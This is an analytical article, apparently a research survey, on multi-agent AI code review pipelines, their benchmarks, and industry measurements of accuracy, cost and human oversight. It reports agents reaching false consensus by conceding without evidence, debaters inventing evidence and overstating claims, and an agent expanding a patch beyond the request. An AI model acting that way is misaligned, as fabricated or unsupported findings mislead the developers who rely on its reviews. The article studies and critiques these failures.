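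For bugs in real repositories, the agents run the whole procedure on a written plan and then on the code, with at most two passes for each. One bug can therefore take up to 40 calls to reviewers and critics.

### More tasks solved, at a price

Qiu and Gill compared six methods on 105 programming-contest tasks from LiveCodeBench, 57 of them hard. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, now about a year old, for every role. One of the six methods, *MARS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), replaces open debate between agents with a version of academic peer review. An author agent writes an answer, three reviewers judge it without seeing each other's comments, and a meta-reviewer weighs their reasons and tells the author what to revise.

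| Method | Agents | All 105 tasks | 57 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1 | 77% | 35 |
| One agent that criticises and revises its own code | 1 | 77% | 35 |
| Main agent and one reviewer | 2 | 77% | 36 |
| Main agent and two separate reviewers | 3 | 75% | 34 |
| MARS | 5 | 82% | 39 |
| Adversarial Review | 3 | 87% | 43 |

Adding one or two separate reviewers made no difference. Adversarial Review solved ten more tasks than the single agent, eight of them hard, and five more than MARS. (One passage in the paper credits MARS with 85% and 43 hard tasks, but the five-point lead it reports elsewhere fits the table.)

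Adversarial Review's five-task lead over MARS could be luck. The evidence for a real difference is strongest if Adversarial Review solved every task that MARS solved plus five more. Even then, two equally good methods would produce a 5–0 split in one direction or the other about 6% of the time. Any task that only MARS solved would make the evidence weaker. The ten-task lead over the single agent is more convincing.

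The critic may not be the only reason for the improvement, though. In the designs with one or two reviewers, the main agent edited its code once. MARS allowed two rounds, and Adversarial Review let the main agent keep revising. Qiu and Gill didn't test a lone reviewer with repeated revisions, so the table can't separate the effect of a critic from the effect of more revisions.

They then ran three of the methods on all 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified. Adversarial Review fixed 75.2% of the bugs, MARS 72.6% and the single agent 71.6%. Adversarial Review fixed 18 more bugs than the single agent, but whether that could be chance depends on how many bugs only one of the two fixed, which the paper doesn't report. If there were 50 such bugs (34 fixed only by Adversarial Review and 16 only by the single agent), a gap this large would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. If there were 100 (59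 and 41), it would occur by chance about 9% of the time.

Part of Adversarial Review's gain here may come from its planning step rather than the critic's arguments. Its prompt required the main agent to write down the root cause, the alternatives it had ruled out and the files it would touch, and then have that plan reviewed. The prompts for the other two methods didn't require a written plan.

It used about 4.5 times as many tokens as the single agent. A team could use those tokens for several independent attempts and run tests to choose between them, but Qiu and Gill did not compare against that approach.

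### False consensus

Qiu and Gill measured the reviews themselves on *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026), a benchmark of 350 real pull requests and the comments human reviewers made on them. An agent reviews the diff, and a judge model decides which of its comments raise the same issue as a human comment.

The score is F1, which combines two rates. Precision (P) is the share of the agent's comments that match a human one, and recall (R) is the share of the human comments that the agent matched. Then

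F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If the humans raised four issues and the agent made five comments, two of which matched, precision is 0.4, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.44. An agent can't raise its score much by posting a large number of comments, because its precision falls.

| Method | F1 on 100 pull requests |
|---|---|
| Adversarial Review, revised prompts | 0.533 |
| Two separate reviewers | 0.503 |
| MARS | 0.501 |
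| One reviewer | 0.495 |
| Adversarial Review, original prompts | 0.457 |

The method that had written the best code produced the worst reviews when it used its original prompts. A single reviewer did better without the critic. Qiu and Gill examined individual pull requests and described two ways this happened.

In one case, the reviewer reported a real bug along with two or three vague concerns. The critic endorsed all of them and added another speculative bug. The final review had five comments, three of which the judge marked as fabricated, and its F1 was 0.250.

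In the other case, the reviewer approved the change and the critic correctly objected that it contained a bug. The reviewer replied with a general argument about the file and cited no code. The critic gave in, and the review left out the bug. Its F1 was 0.286, compared with 0.667 for MARS, which reported the bug.

Qiu and Gill call this false consensus, meaning that the agents agree on something the evidence doesn't support. The protocol encourages it because the discussion ends only when both sides agree or the rounds run out, so conceding is the easiest way to finish. To anyone who sees only the final review, the agreement looks like independent confirmation.

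The second case also breaks a rule of evidence that Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, express mathematically. Like a verifier's approval, each message should multiply the odds that a fault is real by

P(message | the fault is real) / P(message | the fault is not real).

If a reviewer defends its verdict equally confidently whether it is right or wrong, the likelihood ratio is 1, so its rebuttal should not change the odds that the verdict is right. A line of code that contradicts the critic should raise those odds, because the reviewer would be very unlikely to find one if the critic were right.

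### Three kinds of verdict

Qiu and Gill fixed the protocol by changing only the prompts. The critic now chooses one of three verdicts, and the reviewer must respond to each in a specific way.

| Critic's verdict | When it applies | What the reviewer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Every finding is real and nothing is missing | Keep every finding unchanged |
| Disagree, with evidence | The critic can cite code that contradicts a finding | Correct the finding or drop it |
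| Disagree, without evidence | The critic doubts a finding but can't cite code against it | Cite code that confirms the fault and keep the finding, or cite code that refutes it and drop the finding |

F1 rose from 0.457 to 0.533, but the three verdicts may not have caused the whole improvement. The new prompt also required the reviewer to include any missed bug that the critic had found, which alone would have prevented the failure in the second case. It is harder to see how the changes would prevent the failure in the first case, because the critic can still agree with a list of weak findings, and the reviewer must now keep them all.

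The rule for unsupported doubts can leave a reviewer unable to defend a correct finding. In the account lock example, suppose the reviewer reports that a customer with a locked account can still log in from the phone app. The critic doubts this because nothing in the diff mentions a phone app. The prompt requires the reviewer to confirm the fault with code in the diff, but the mobile handler isn't there because the implementer forgot to change it. A working pipeline should accept code from anywhere in the repository as evidence, as well as the output of a test.

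### Were the new prompts tested fairly?

Qiu and Gill found the two failures among the 100 pull requests, rewrote the prompts to prevent them, and scored the new prompts on the same 100, so the new wording may only suit those cases. They could have tested it more fairly on the other 250 of the 350 pull requests Kumar had released. The other methods also didn't get revised prompts.

The paper gives no margin of error for F1. If scores for individual pull requests had a standard deviation of 0.25, which is a guess, the average over 100 pull requests would have a standard error of 0.025. The improvement of 0.076 over the original prompts would then probably be real, at least for these pull requests. The lead of 0.030 over two separate reviewers, which need no critic, could easily be due to chance.

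The score also depends on what the human reviewers wrote. As in *SLR-Eval*, an agent gets no credit for a real fault that the humans missed. Human comments may concern the design of a change, while Qiu and Gill's prompts asked only for bugs, logic errors and missing edge cases. F1 therefore measures how closely an agent's findings match these reviewers' comments, which is related to but different from how many bugs it finds.

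To check the judge model, Kumar relabelled 30 of its decisions without seeing its answers and agreed with it on 25, for a kappa of 0.75. With so few cases, the true kappa could be anywhere from about 0.55 to 0.95. A second judge model agreed with the first less closely, with a kappa of 0.62 on 127 comments.

The two papers' numbers are also hard to reconcile. None of the eight models Kumar tested found more than about 31% of the issues that humans had raised. With that recall, even perfect precision gives an F1 of only 0.48, yet Qiu and Gill's single reviewer scored 0.495. Either Sonnet 4.5 found considerably more than Kumar's models did, or the two papers count matches differently. Comparing F1 scores only within Qiu and Gill's table is safer.

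All eight models in Kumar's experiment scored lower when the prompt contained surrounding code and outlines of the tests as well as the diff. On issues that depended on unchanged code in the same file, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 0.22 to 0.10 on Kumar's overall score. This seems to contradict the advice to let reviewers look beyond the diff, but a program had selected the extra material, and the problem lay in files outside the diff in only 12% of the pull requests. The results are a reason not to pad a reviewer's prompt. The experiment didn't test reviewers that can search for related code, such as a forgotten login route, themselves.

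### One patch that improved and one that grew

Two bugs from SWE-bench Verified, both from the run with the original prompts, show how the critic can make the code better or worse.

Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, had a bug in charts that shared an axis. Clearing one of them brought back labels that the user had hidden. The single agent and MARS both let the program erase the setting and then added code to restore it, in patches of 45 and 50 lines. Both patches failed the hidden tests. In Adversarial Review, the reviewer made the same mistake at first, but the critic noticed it. The main agent then changed the function that erased the setting, and its patch of about 20 lines passed.

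The other bug report was a request for Astropy, a library for astronomers, to support an extra option when writing tables in a certain text format. The single agent's 24-line patch forwarded the option to the writing code and passed the tests. In Adversarial Review, the reviewer asked during planning, "what if the user calls read() separately?" The critic didn't object that this was outside the request. The main agent added a new reading method and removed an existing setting, and the 32-line patch failed.

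Qiu and Gill blame the failure on these additions. That is plausible, but they don't report a run without them, so the error could also be in how the agent wrote them. The reviewer's question was reasonable, since people who write a table often want to read it back, but neither agent had the job of deciding whether it belonged to this bug report. A critic that checks only whether a concern is real will let a patch grow, because there are always more real concerns than the request covers. Qiu and Gill suggest adding a critic that checks scope.

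### What earlier experiments with debate found

Adversarial Review is a restricted form of multi-agent debate. In a debate, several models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own, until they vote or a judge decides. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) surveyed 141 studies and found that most use nearly the same design, more from convention than because of systematic comparison with alternatives.

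Debate between agents often does no better than methods that need less computation. *Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2023) tested several kinds of debate on seven sets of questions, mainly with GPT-3.5. None reliably beat self-consistency, which samples several answers from one model and takes the most common. In a debate between an "angel" and a "devil", the final answers were worse than the angel's first answers, because the devil had to disagree even when the angel was right.

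Smit and colleagues then told the devil agent how often to agree. With a high rate of agreement, accuracy on medical questions rose by about 15%, and this form of debate went from the worst method tested to the best. They chose the rate using 376 questions from the same collection they used for their record result, so it has some of the same problem as Qiu and Gill's. On arithmetic puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, more agreement made the results worse. This makes sense because contradiction does harm when the first answer is usually right and helps when it is usually wrong, so no single level of scepticism will suit both a strong implementer and a weak one.

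The original MARS experiments, on general knowledge, science and school mathematics, focused on token use. On hard science questions with GPT-4o-mini, MARS was right 48.3% of the time using 7,903 tokens per question, and debate was right 47.5% of the time using 17,083. Accuracy there did not suffer because the MARS reviewers didn't talk to each other. But on the easier general-knowledge questions, self-consistency scored 85.0% against 85.7% for MARS, with about a third of the tokens.

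Chen and colleagues studied a task closer to code review, in which two models had to decide whether another model's answer contained a mistake. They compared debaters who tried to win, debaters who tried to agree, and debaters who tried to supply evidence the other had missed. The last group had to quote their evidence, and a program checked each quote against the source. The table shows F2, a version of F1 that gives more weight to recall, averaged over ten runs.

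| Design | With Llama 3.1, about as good | With Mistral Small, weaker |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| Debate to win | 62.1 | 42.9 |
| Debate to agree | 82.1 | 76.9 |
| Debate to supply evidence | 83.5 | 79.4 |

Debaters did very badly when they tried to win, because they invented evidence and overstated their case. When the aim was to agree, they settled disputes largely without regard to who was right, which is false consensus again. Asking for evidence worked best, but the gain was small, and GPT-4o-mini would have done better alone than with a weaker partner. These results come from old models, but the automatic check of quotes would be easy to add to Adversarial Review, where only the agents check that a cited line exists.

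*Is Multi-Agent Debate (MAD) the Silver Bullet?* (Chun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on a software task, translating 250 programs from one programming language to another. Three agents debated how to translate each program, and a fourth acted as judge. 45% of the translations passed all their tests, compared with 67% when the same model used an existing method without debate. More of the debated translations ran without errors (93% against 88%), so the debate seems to have fixed errors that stopped programs from running without making the programs behave correctly.

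In 115 translation debates, the judge found no acceptable answer. In 62% of these, most agents had begun by disagreeing and ended by agreeing, which Chun and colleagues call forceful agreement. This was much rarer in code summarisation, at 6% of failures. However, the prompt had ordered the second agent to disagree with the first, so some of the early disagreement was artificial, and an agent that dropped it wasn't always giving in. When the judge could reject every answer, explain why and restart the debate, the pass rate recovered to 67%, which only matched the method without debate.

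*SWE-Debate* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result, a 6.7% improvement in the rate of fixed bugs. Its agents debate where a bug is before anyone edits the code. A program first traces several chains of connected functions and classes through which the fault could have spread, and the agents then argue over which chain to follow and how to change it. When Li and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time, removing the multiple chains reduced performance most. The debate may have helped mainly because it gave the agents different places to look.

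### Checking advice before the agent sees it

*Opera* (Mei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that gives the critic a narrower job. The critic follows a coding agent while it works. It checks on the agent at regular intervals and whenever something notable happens, such as a repeated action, a failed command or a claim that the work is finished. It doesn't have to comment. If it does, it must choose one problem, cite evidence, propose the smallest correction and state how to tell whether the problem is gone.

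A separate audit then accepts or rejects this advice but can't rewrite it. It rejects advice that lacks evidence, repeats earlier advice or suggests optional improvements unrelated to the task. Such an audit might have kept the extra reading method out of the Astropy patch. Opera also records separately whether the agent followed the advice and whether the problem went away. In one example, the agent added the safety check that the critic had asked for, but the test still failed.

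Mei and colleagues tested Opera with Qwen3.8-27B as the coding agent and GPT-5.6 Sol as the critic. On 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, the share solved rose from 75.3% to 79.3%. Four other kinds of critic reached between 77.3% and 78.7%, and Opera's own results had a standard deviation of 3.5 points between runs, so these results don't show that its audit makes a difference. On DeepSWE, a harder benchmark, Opera raised the share solved from 32.4% to 41.3%, and the next best critic reached 39.5%. Having a critic mattered more than the critic's design. Some of the gain probably came from the critic being the stronger model, although Mei and colleagues report that most agents also improved when they acted as their own critics.

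Gains were generally smaller where the agent already did well, which is a reason to call in a critic only when the work seems doubtful. *iMAD* (2025) makes this argument for debate, which typically uses three to five times as many tokens as one agent and sometimes replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Qiu and Gill likewise suggest using their loop only when the main agent is uncertain or the patch touches risky code. On SWE-bench Verified, the single agent fixed 358 of the 500 bugs, and on those the critic could only use more tokens or break a correct fix. But an agent that has misread a bug report might show no uncertainty, so risk is the safer trigger. A change to how customers log in, for example, would go to the critic however confident the main agent was.

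## What have teams that use these pipelines measured?

Teams that review real changes count what they can observe, such as how many of the reviewer's comments developers acted on, because they don't know what the reviewer should have found. Researchers do know this in experiments with planted bugs or hidden tests. Most of the published figures come from companies that sell an AI reviewer or the models behind it.

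### What the usual measures count

Suppose an AI reviewer makes three comments on the account lock, asking for a clearer error message, a better variable name and one more test. The implementer makes all three changes, so the acceptance rate is 100%, and nobody marks a comment as wrong. The mobile route is still open, but it causes no visible errors, so nobody reverts (undoes) the merged change. The team learns about the fault only if somebody notices that a locked account still works from the phone app.

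| Measure | What it can show | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Comments accepted | Whether developers find the comments worth acting on | Serious faults that the reviewer missed |
| Findings marked wrong | False alarms that somebody bothered to report | False alarms that people ignored, and all missed faults |
| Share of changes reverted | Faults that appeared quickly and that the team fixed by undoing the change | Faults that the team fixed with a new change, switched off or never noticed |
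| Defects that reach users | The harm that review should prevent | Defects that nobody has discovered yet, and which check failed |
| Review time | How long the author waits | Whether a fast review was efficient or careless |

The number of defects that reach users is the closest measure of what a team wants to know, but these defects take the longest to appear. The number also depends on how good the code was before review.

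### How Anthropic reviews Claude Code

*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026, with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt) describes a working pipeline in unusual detail. Before a pull request is opened, Claude runs the tests and the build, and a second agent reviews the diff in a fresh context. Once the pull request is open, automatic tests run on several platforms. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, verifier agents vote on each finding, and the pull request's author receives the findings that pass the vote, in order of severity. A separate review covers security. A failed test or an unresolved finding from either review blocks the merge.

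A classifier also estimates the risk of the change and decides whether zero, one or two people must approve it. An agent's approval never counts as a person's. Some parts of the code always need a person's approval. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the developer paddo (2026) lists billing, the program that updates Claude Code on users' machines, and the files that control the automatic tests.

After approval, the checks run again on the latest version of the code. Anthropic's employees use the new version first, and it then reaches customers gradually. If something breaks, the team can switch a feature off or revert the change.

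The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author. It tracks how many people approve each pull request, how many comments they write and how long the change waits for them. It also tracks reverts and incidents (failures in the released product), because spending less time on review doesn't help if people then spend that time on repairs.

From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, and the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. The number of reverts may still have gone up. If pull requests had exactly doubled and the reverted share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would have had 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 times as many reverts.

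The reverted share would also fall if agents split the same work into smaller pull requests, or if the team dealt with more faults by switching features off instead of reverting them. Wang compares the team only with its own past, and newer models may have written better code even before review. A very effective review process could have produced these figures, but they can't show how much of the improvement came from review.

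According to paddo, one pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, and the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. The team also turns past incidents into test cases for the reviewer. It keeps a change to the reviewer's prompts, tools or model only if the change raises the reviewer's score on those cases. These tests measure missed faults directly, but only the kinds of faults that somebody has already discovered.

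Paddo mainly objects that every reviewer in this process is Claude. In paddo's own projects, Codex, Grok or Gemini also reviews the code. Over five weeks in September and October 2026, 51 of these reviews covered changes that Claude had already reviewed, and 29 of the 51 found at least one serious bug. One bug let a user read another user's files.

These numbers are rough, as paddo acknowledges. The serious bugs came from only about ten changes, and one large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews. Some code was added between the two reviews, so some of the bugs were in code Claude had not reviewed. Claude also judged which of the other models' findings were right. The log has no repeat Claude reviews of the same changes for comparison.

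### Anthropic's Code Review product

Anthropic sells its bug-finding agents as a product called Code Review. The March launch announcement, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), reports that the share of Anthropic's own pull requests getting substantive review comments rose from 16% before the company used the agents to 54% after. One would expect an increase after adding an agent that writes review comments. The announcement doesn't report how many of the comments led to a fix or how many bugs the agents missed.

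Code Review had findings on 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, averaging 7.5 per pull request. For pull requests with fewer than 50 changed lines, it had findings on 31% and averaged 0.5. In one case, though, a single changed line would have broken authentication for a live service, and the engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught it.

The product can also find faults outside the diff. While reviewing a change to TrueNAS, an open-source storage system, it found an older bug in nearby code that wiped stored encryption keys every time the system synchronised. A reviewer that looks this far might find the forgotten mobile login route. But this takes effort, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions a reviewer on the Claude Code team that spent most of its effort on code that predated the change.

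Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the product's findings as incorrect. The actual share may be higher, because this figure leaves out incorrect findings that engineers ignored instead of marking.

### GitHub's team of eight

GitHub's Copilot code reviewer is very widely used, as the title of GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* indicates. The reviewer now comes in three tiers, described in *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Pogorelec, 1 December 2026). In each tier, several agents review the change independently, and the system combines their findings into one review.

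| Tier | Reviewers | How the system filters findings | Estimated share of issues caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | 4 | Enough reviewers must report the same issue | 57% |
| Balanced | 3 | Another agent checks the findings | 61% |
| Max | 8, using three models | Another agent checks and combines the findings | 67% |

Lite's voting rule suppresses some false alarms, but it can also discard a real bug that only one reviewer spotted. If one of the four searched the repository and found the open mobile route, the other three could outvote it. The higher tiers instead use a checking agent that can look at files outside the diff. In one example, a reviewer warned that an app would crash if a product was missing. Another file showed that the app already handled this case, which gave Copilot a reason to drop the warning.

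GitHub compared reviewers on ReviewBench, a benchmark of 219 pull requests from open-source projects. Its answer key draws on several sources (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026). With a budget of $3 per review, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2% of the critical bugs, and the best setup with a single model caught 61.3%. This comparison is fairer than most in this field because both setups had the same pull requests and the same budget. But GitHub used ReviewBench to develop the three tiers, so its products may do somewhat worse on other code.

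GitHub's trials on real work were much larger, covering 1.4 million pull requests for Lite and Balanced, and 30,000 internal reviews at GitHub and its parent company, Microsoft, for Max. Balanced had the highest share of comments that pointed to real issues, at 75%, so at least a quarter of the comments in every tier did not. About a quarter of the second-model findings in paddo's log were also wrong. The figure of under 1% for Anthropic's product probably reflects how rarely engineers report false alarms more than how rarely they occur. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Code Review*, a developer's account of using 22 pairs of agents on more than 500 pull requests, also describes high false-alarm rates when a model reviews code in a single pass.

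GitHub's figures for Max don't fit well with those for Balanced. Balanced leaves just over one comment per review and finds about 0.8 real issues. If that is 61% of the issues, the average pull request contains about 1.3. Max should then find about 0.9 real issues per review, but it leaves about two comments. Either around half of its comments are wrong, or the internal pull requests contained more issues. The second explanation is quite plausible, and if it is right, the tiers' catch rates aren't directly comparable.

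### LinkedIn and accepted suggestions

LinkedIn built an AI code reviewer for its own engineers. According to a conference abstract by one of them, Chen (2026), they open tens of thousands of pull requests a week in about 10,000 repositories. Several agents with different models review each change independently, as in Copilot's Max tier.

According to InfoQ's *AI Code Review at Scale* (2026), LinkedIn treats a finding as well supported when several agents report it. It checks findings from a single agent separately instead of automatically discarding them, as a simple vote would. The system also removes cosmetic and irrelevant suggestions before developers see them.

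To measure acceptance, LinkedIn compared 5,230 review comments from 1,727 pull requests with the code that developers finally merged. They had adopted 63.9% of the suggestions, with large differences between categories:

| Type of suggestion | Accepted |
|---|---|
| Concurrency bugs (faults in the timing of simultaneous operations) | 100% |
| Logic errors | 80% |
| Bug fixes | 58.1% |
| Refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) | 43.5% |
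| Security fixes | 40.6% |

The low acceptance rate for security warnings could mean that most of them were false, or that developers merged code with real security holes. InfoQ doesn't report how many comments were about concurrency bugs, so the 100% rate for those may come from only a few.

Comparing comments with merged code is more reliable than waiting for developers to click "accept", but it doesn't prove that the comment caused the change, because the author or a colleague might have fixed the problem anyway. LinkedIn could test this by generating comments on some pull requests without posting them, then counting how often developers made the same changes on their own.

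Orkes, whose software LinkedIn uses to coordinate its agents, makes a larger claim about LinkedIn. Gartner's *How LinkedIn Turned Code Review Into a Multi-Agent Pipeline* (2026), a conference session listing, advertises 18 times the throughput with the same review capacity. The listing doesn't mention defects, and a team could also raise throughput by reviewing less carefully.

### Cloudflare's approvals

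Cloudflare, which runs a large internet network, has published more operating data than most teams. It built its reviewer for its own engineers, but the system runs partly on services Cloudflare sells. In the 30 days up to 9 April 2026, the system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 merge requests (another name for pull requests).

Cloudflare's engineers can override the reviewer by writing "break glass", which forces an approval. They did so in only 0.6% of merge requests, the number Cloudflare is proudest of. But they rarely need to, because the reviewer approves a change that has just one warning, and only about 5% of its findings are critical, the level that always blocks a merge. Developers can also answer a finding with "won't fix", and the system treats it as resolved. The low override rate therefore shows that the reviewer rarely blocks engineers, not that its findings are usually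 right.

Cloudflare assigns reviewers mainly by the size of the diff. A change of ten lines or fewer usually gets a coordinator and one reviewer, while a change of more than 100 lines gets at least seven agents. Changes to files whose paths suggest security always get a full review, so the account lock would get one if its code were in a folder called "auth". The one-line change at Anthropic that would have broken authentication might get only the lightest review if its file path didn't suggest security.

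Other vendors are matching the depth of review to the change. In November, GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) announced a setting that gives routine pull requests a quick review, along with a way to track review outcomes for each repository.

### What a review costs

| Reviewer | Cost per review | Time per review |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Code Review | $15–25 on average | About 20 minutes on average |
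| Copilot Max | $7.90 (median) | 12 minutes (median) |
| Copilot Balanced | $1.18 (median) | About 4 minutes (median) |
| Cloudflare | $0.98 (median), $1.19 (mean) | 3 minutes 39 seconds (median) |
| Copilot Lite | $0.19 (median) | About 4 minutes (median) |

Anthropic's figure is the price to customers in March 2026, Cloudflare's is its own cost that spring, and GitHub's figures come from its later tests. None of these figures includes the time people spend reading comments and dealing with false alarms.

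The cost per change can be much higher than the cost per review, because these pipelines often review a change again after each fix. Cloudflare's reviewer runs 2.7 times on the average merge request, for a total of about $3.25. If a team ran Anthropic's product equally often, it would pay roughly $40 to $70 per pull request.

More thorough reviews also give diminishing returns, much as Adversarial Review used 4.5 times the tokens for a modest gain. Moving from Lite to Balanced costs an extra $0.99 and raises GitHub's estimated catch rate by four points, while moving from Balanced to Max costs another $6.72 and raises it by six. With 1.3 issues per pull request, six points means catching about 0.08 more issues, so each additional issue caught costs a little over $80. That is cheap for catching a hole in a login system but expensive for catching a misleading comment. GitHub designed Lite for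 checks during development and Max for a final pass before merging, which makes sense at these prices.

### Do people look less closely?

An AI reviewer could free people to concentrate on difficult questions or lead them to assume somebody has already checked the code. The people paired with agents in TeamBench approved work within a few minutes, but they were volunteers in an experiment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI.

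Output per developer doubled. AI came to write about 90% of pull requests, and the total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as much to review. Automated review replaced part of the human review. The median reviewer still commented in only about three reviews a month, but approvals without comment roughly doubled.

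The usual quality measures hardly changed. Developers merged about the same share of pull requests and did not later revert a larger share. The researchers estimate that AI use multiplied reverts per developer by 1.4 and all pull requests by 1.8, so the reverted share would have fallen by about a fifth.

He and his colleagues warn that the merge rate means little once review becomes more lenient or automatic. The share of changes reverted is a better measure, but it misses faults that nobody has noticed, and people may notice fewer faults when they read less. The study covers only one company, so it can't show what would have happened there without the order to double output.

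*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that work on AI and has better comparison groups. It compares pull requests that show traces of AI use with those that don't, and uses early 2024, before such traces appeared, as a baseline. Somebody other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without traces of AI use, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with traces.

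Human reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for pull requests with traces of AI, and to 46% for those without. The similar declines suggest that trust in AI-written code isn't the only cause, though some of the pull requests without traces probably contained AI code too. The rate also falls if pull requests get longer and people write the same number of comments on each.

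Atlassian, which sells an AI reviewer called Rovo Dev, reports a similar decline as a success. After a year of use in more than 1,900 of its repositories, people wrote 35.6% fewer review comments and development cycles were 30.8% faster. The agent may have dealt with the minor problems that people used to point out, or people may have stopped reading carefully. Either could also have made the cycles faster.

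None of these results isolates the effect of an agent's approval on the person who sees it. A company could measure this effect by planting the same faults in test changes and showing the agent's verdict to a randomly chosen half of the reviewers. If the reviewers who saw an approval found fewer faults, the approval would be making them less careful.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study based on a survey and interviews, found that 89% of developers reported checking whether AI comments on the pull requests they review are valid. This protects against false alarms but not against faults the agent missed, because those produce no comment to check.

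### What teams choose to track

In a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders*). CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if companies worry about their current reviews.

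That figure doesn't distinguish an agent that reviews its own work in the same context from one that starts a fresh context. Most respondents (82%) said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, but these reviews may not be very deep. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 58% said they understood the intent but not every detail. More respondents said that review had become slower since their organisations adopted AI (38%) than faster (25%).

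*Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) summarises data from 22,000 developers collected by Faros AI, which also sells to software teams. As teams moved from low to high AI use, incidents per pull request rose by 242.7% and the median review duration rose by 441.5%. The data describe heavy use of AI in general, so they don't show whether AI reviewers made things better or worse.

This contrasts with the stable revert rates in He and colleagues' study, but the two studies cover different companies and count different things. A team can have few reverts and many incidents if it usually repairs faults with new changes. To find out whether its own reviewers work, a team has to record the defects that reach users, and few do. In the LeadDev survey, 22% of respondents said their organisations track such defects, 30% said they track how many tokens their AI uses, and 24% said they track no code review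 metrics.

CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of his company's low-risk changes ship without human review. The company records the defects each engineer introduces. If an engineer ships risky changes without asking for a review, a person has to review that engineer's work until the record improves.
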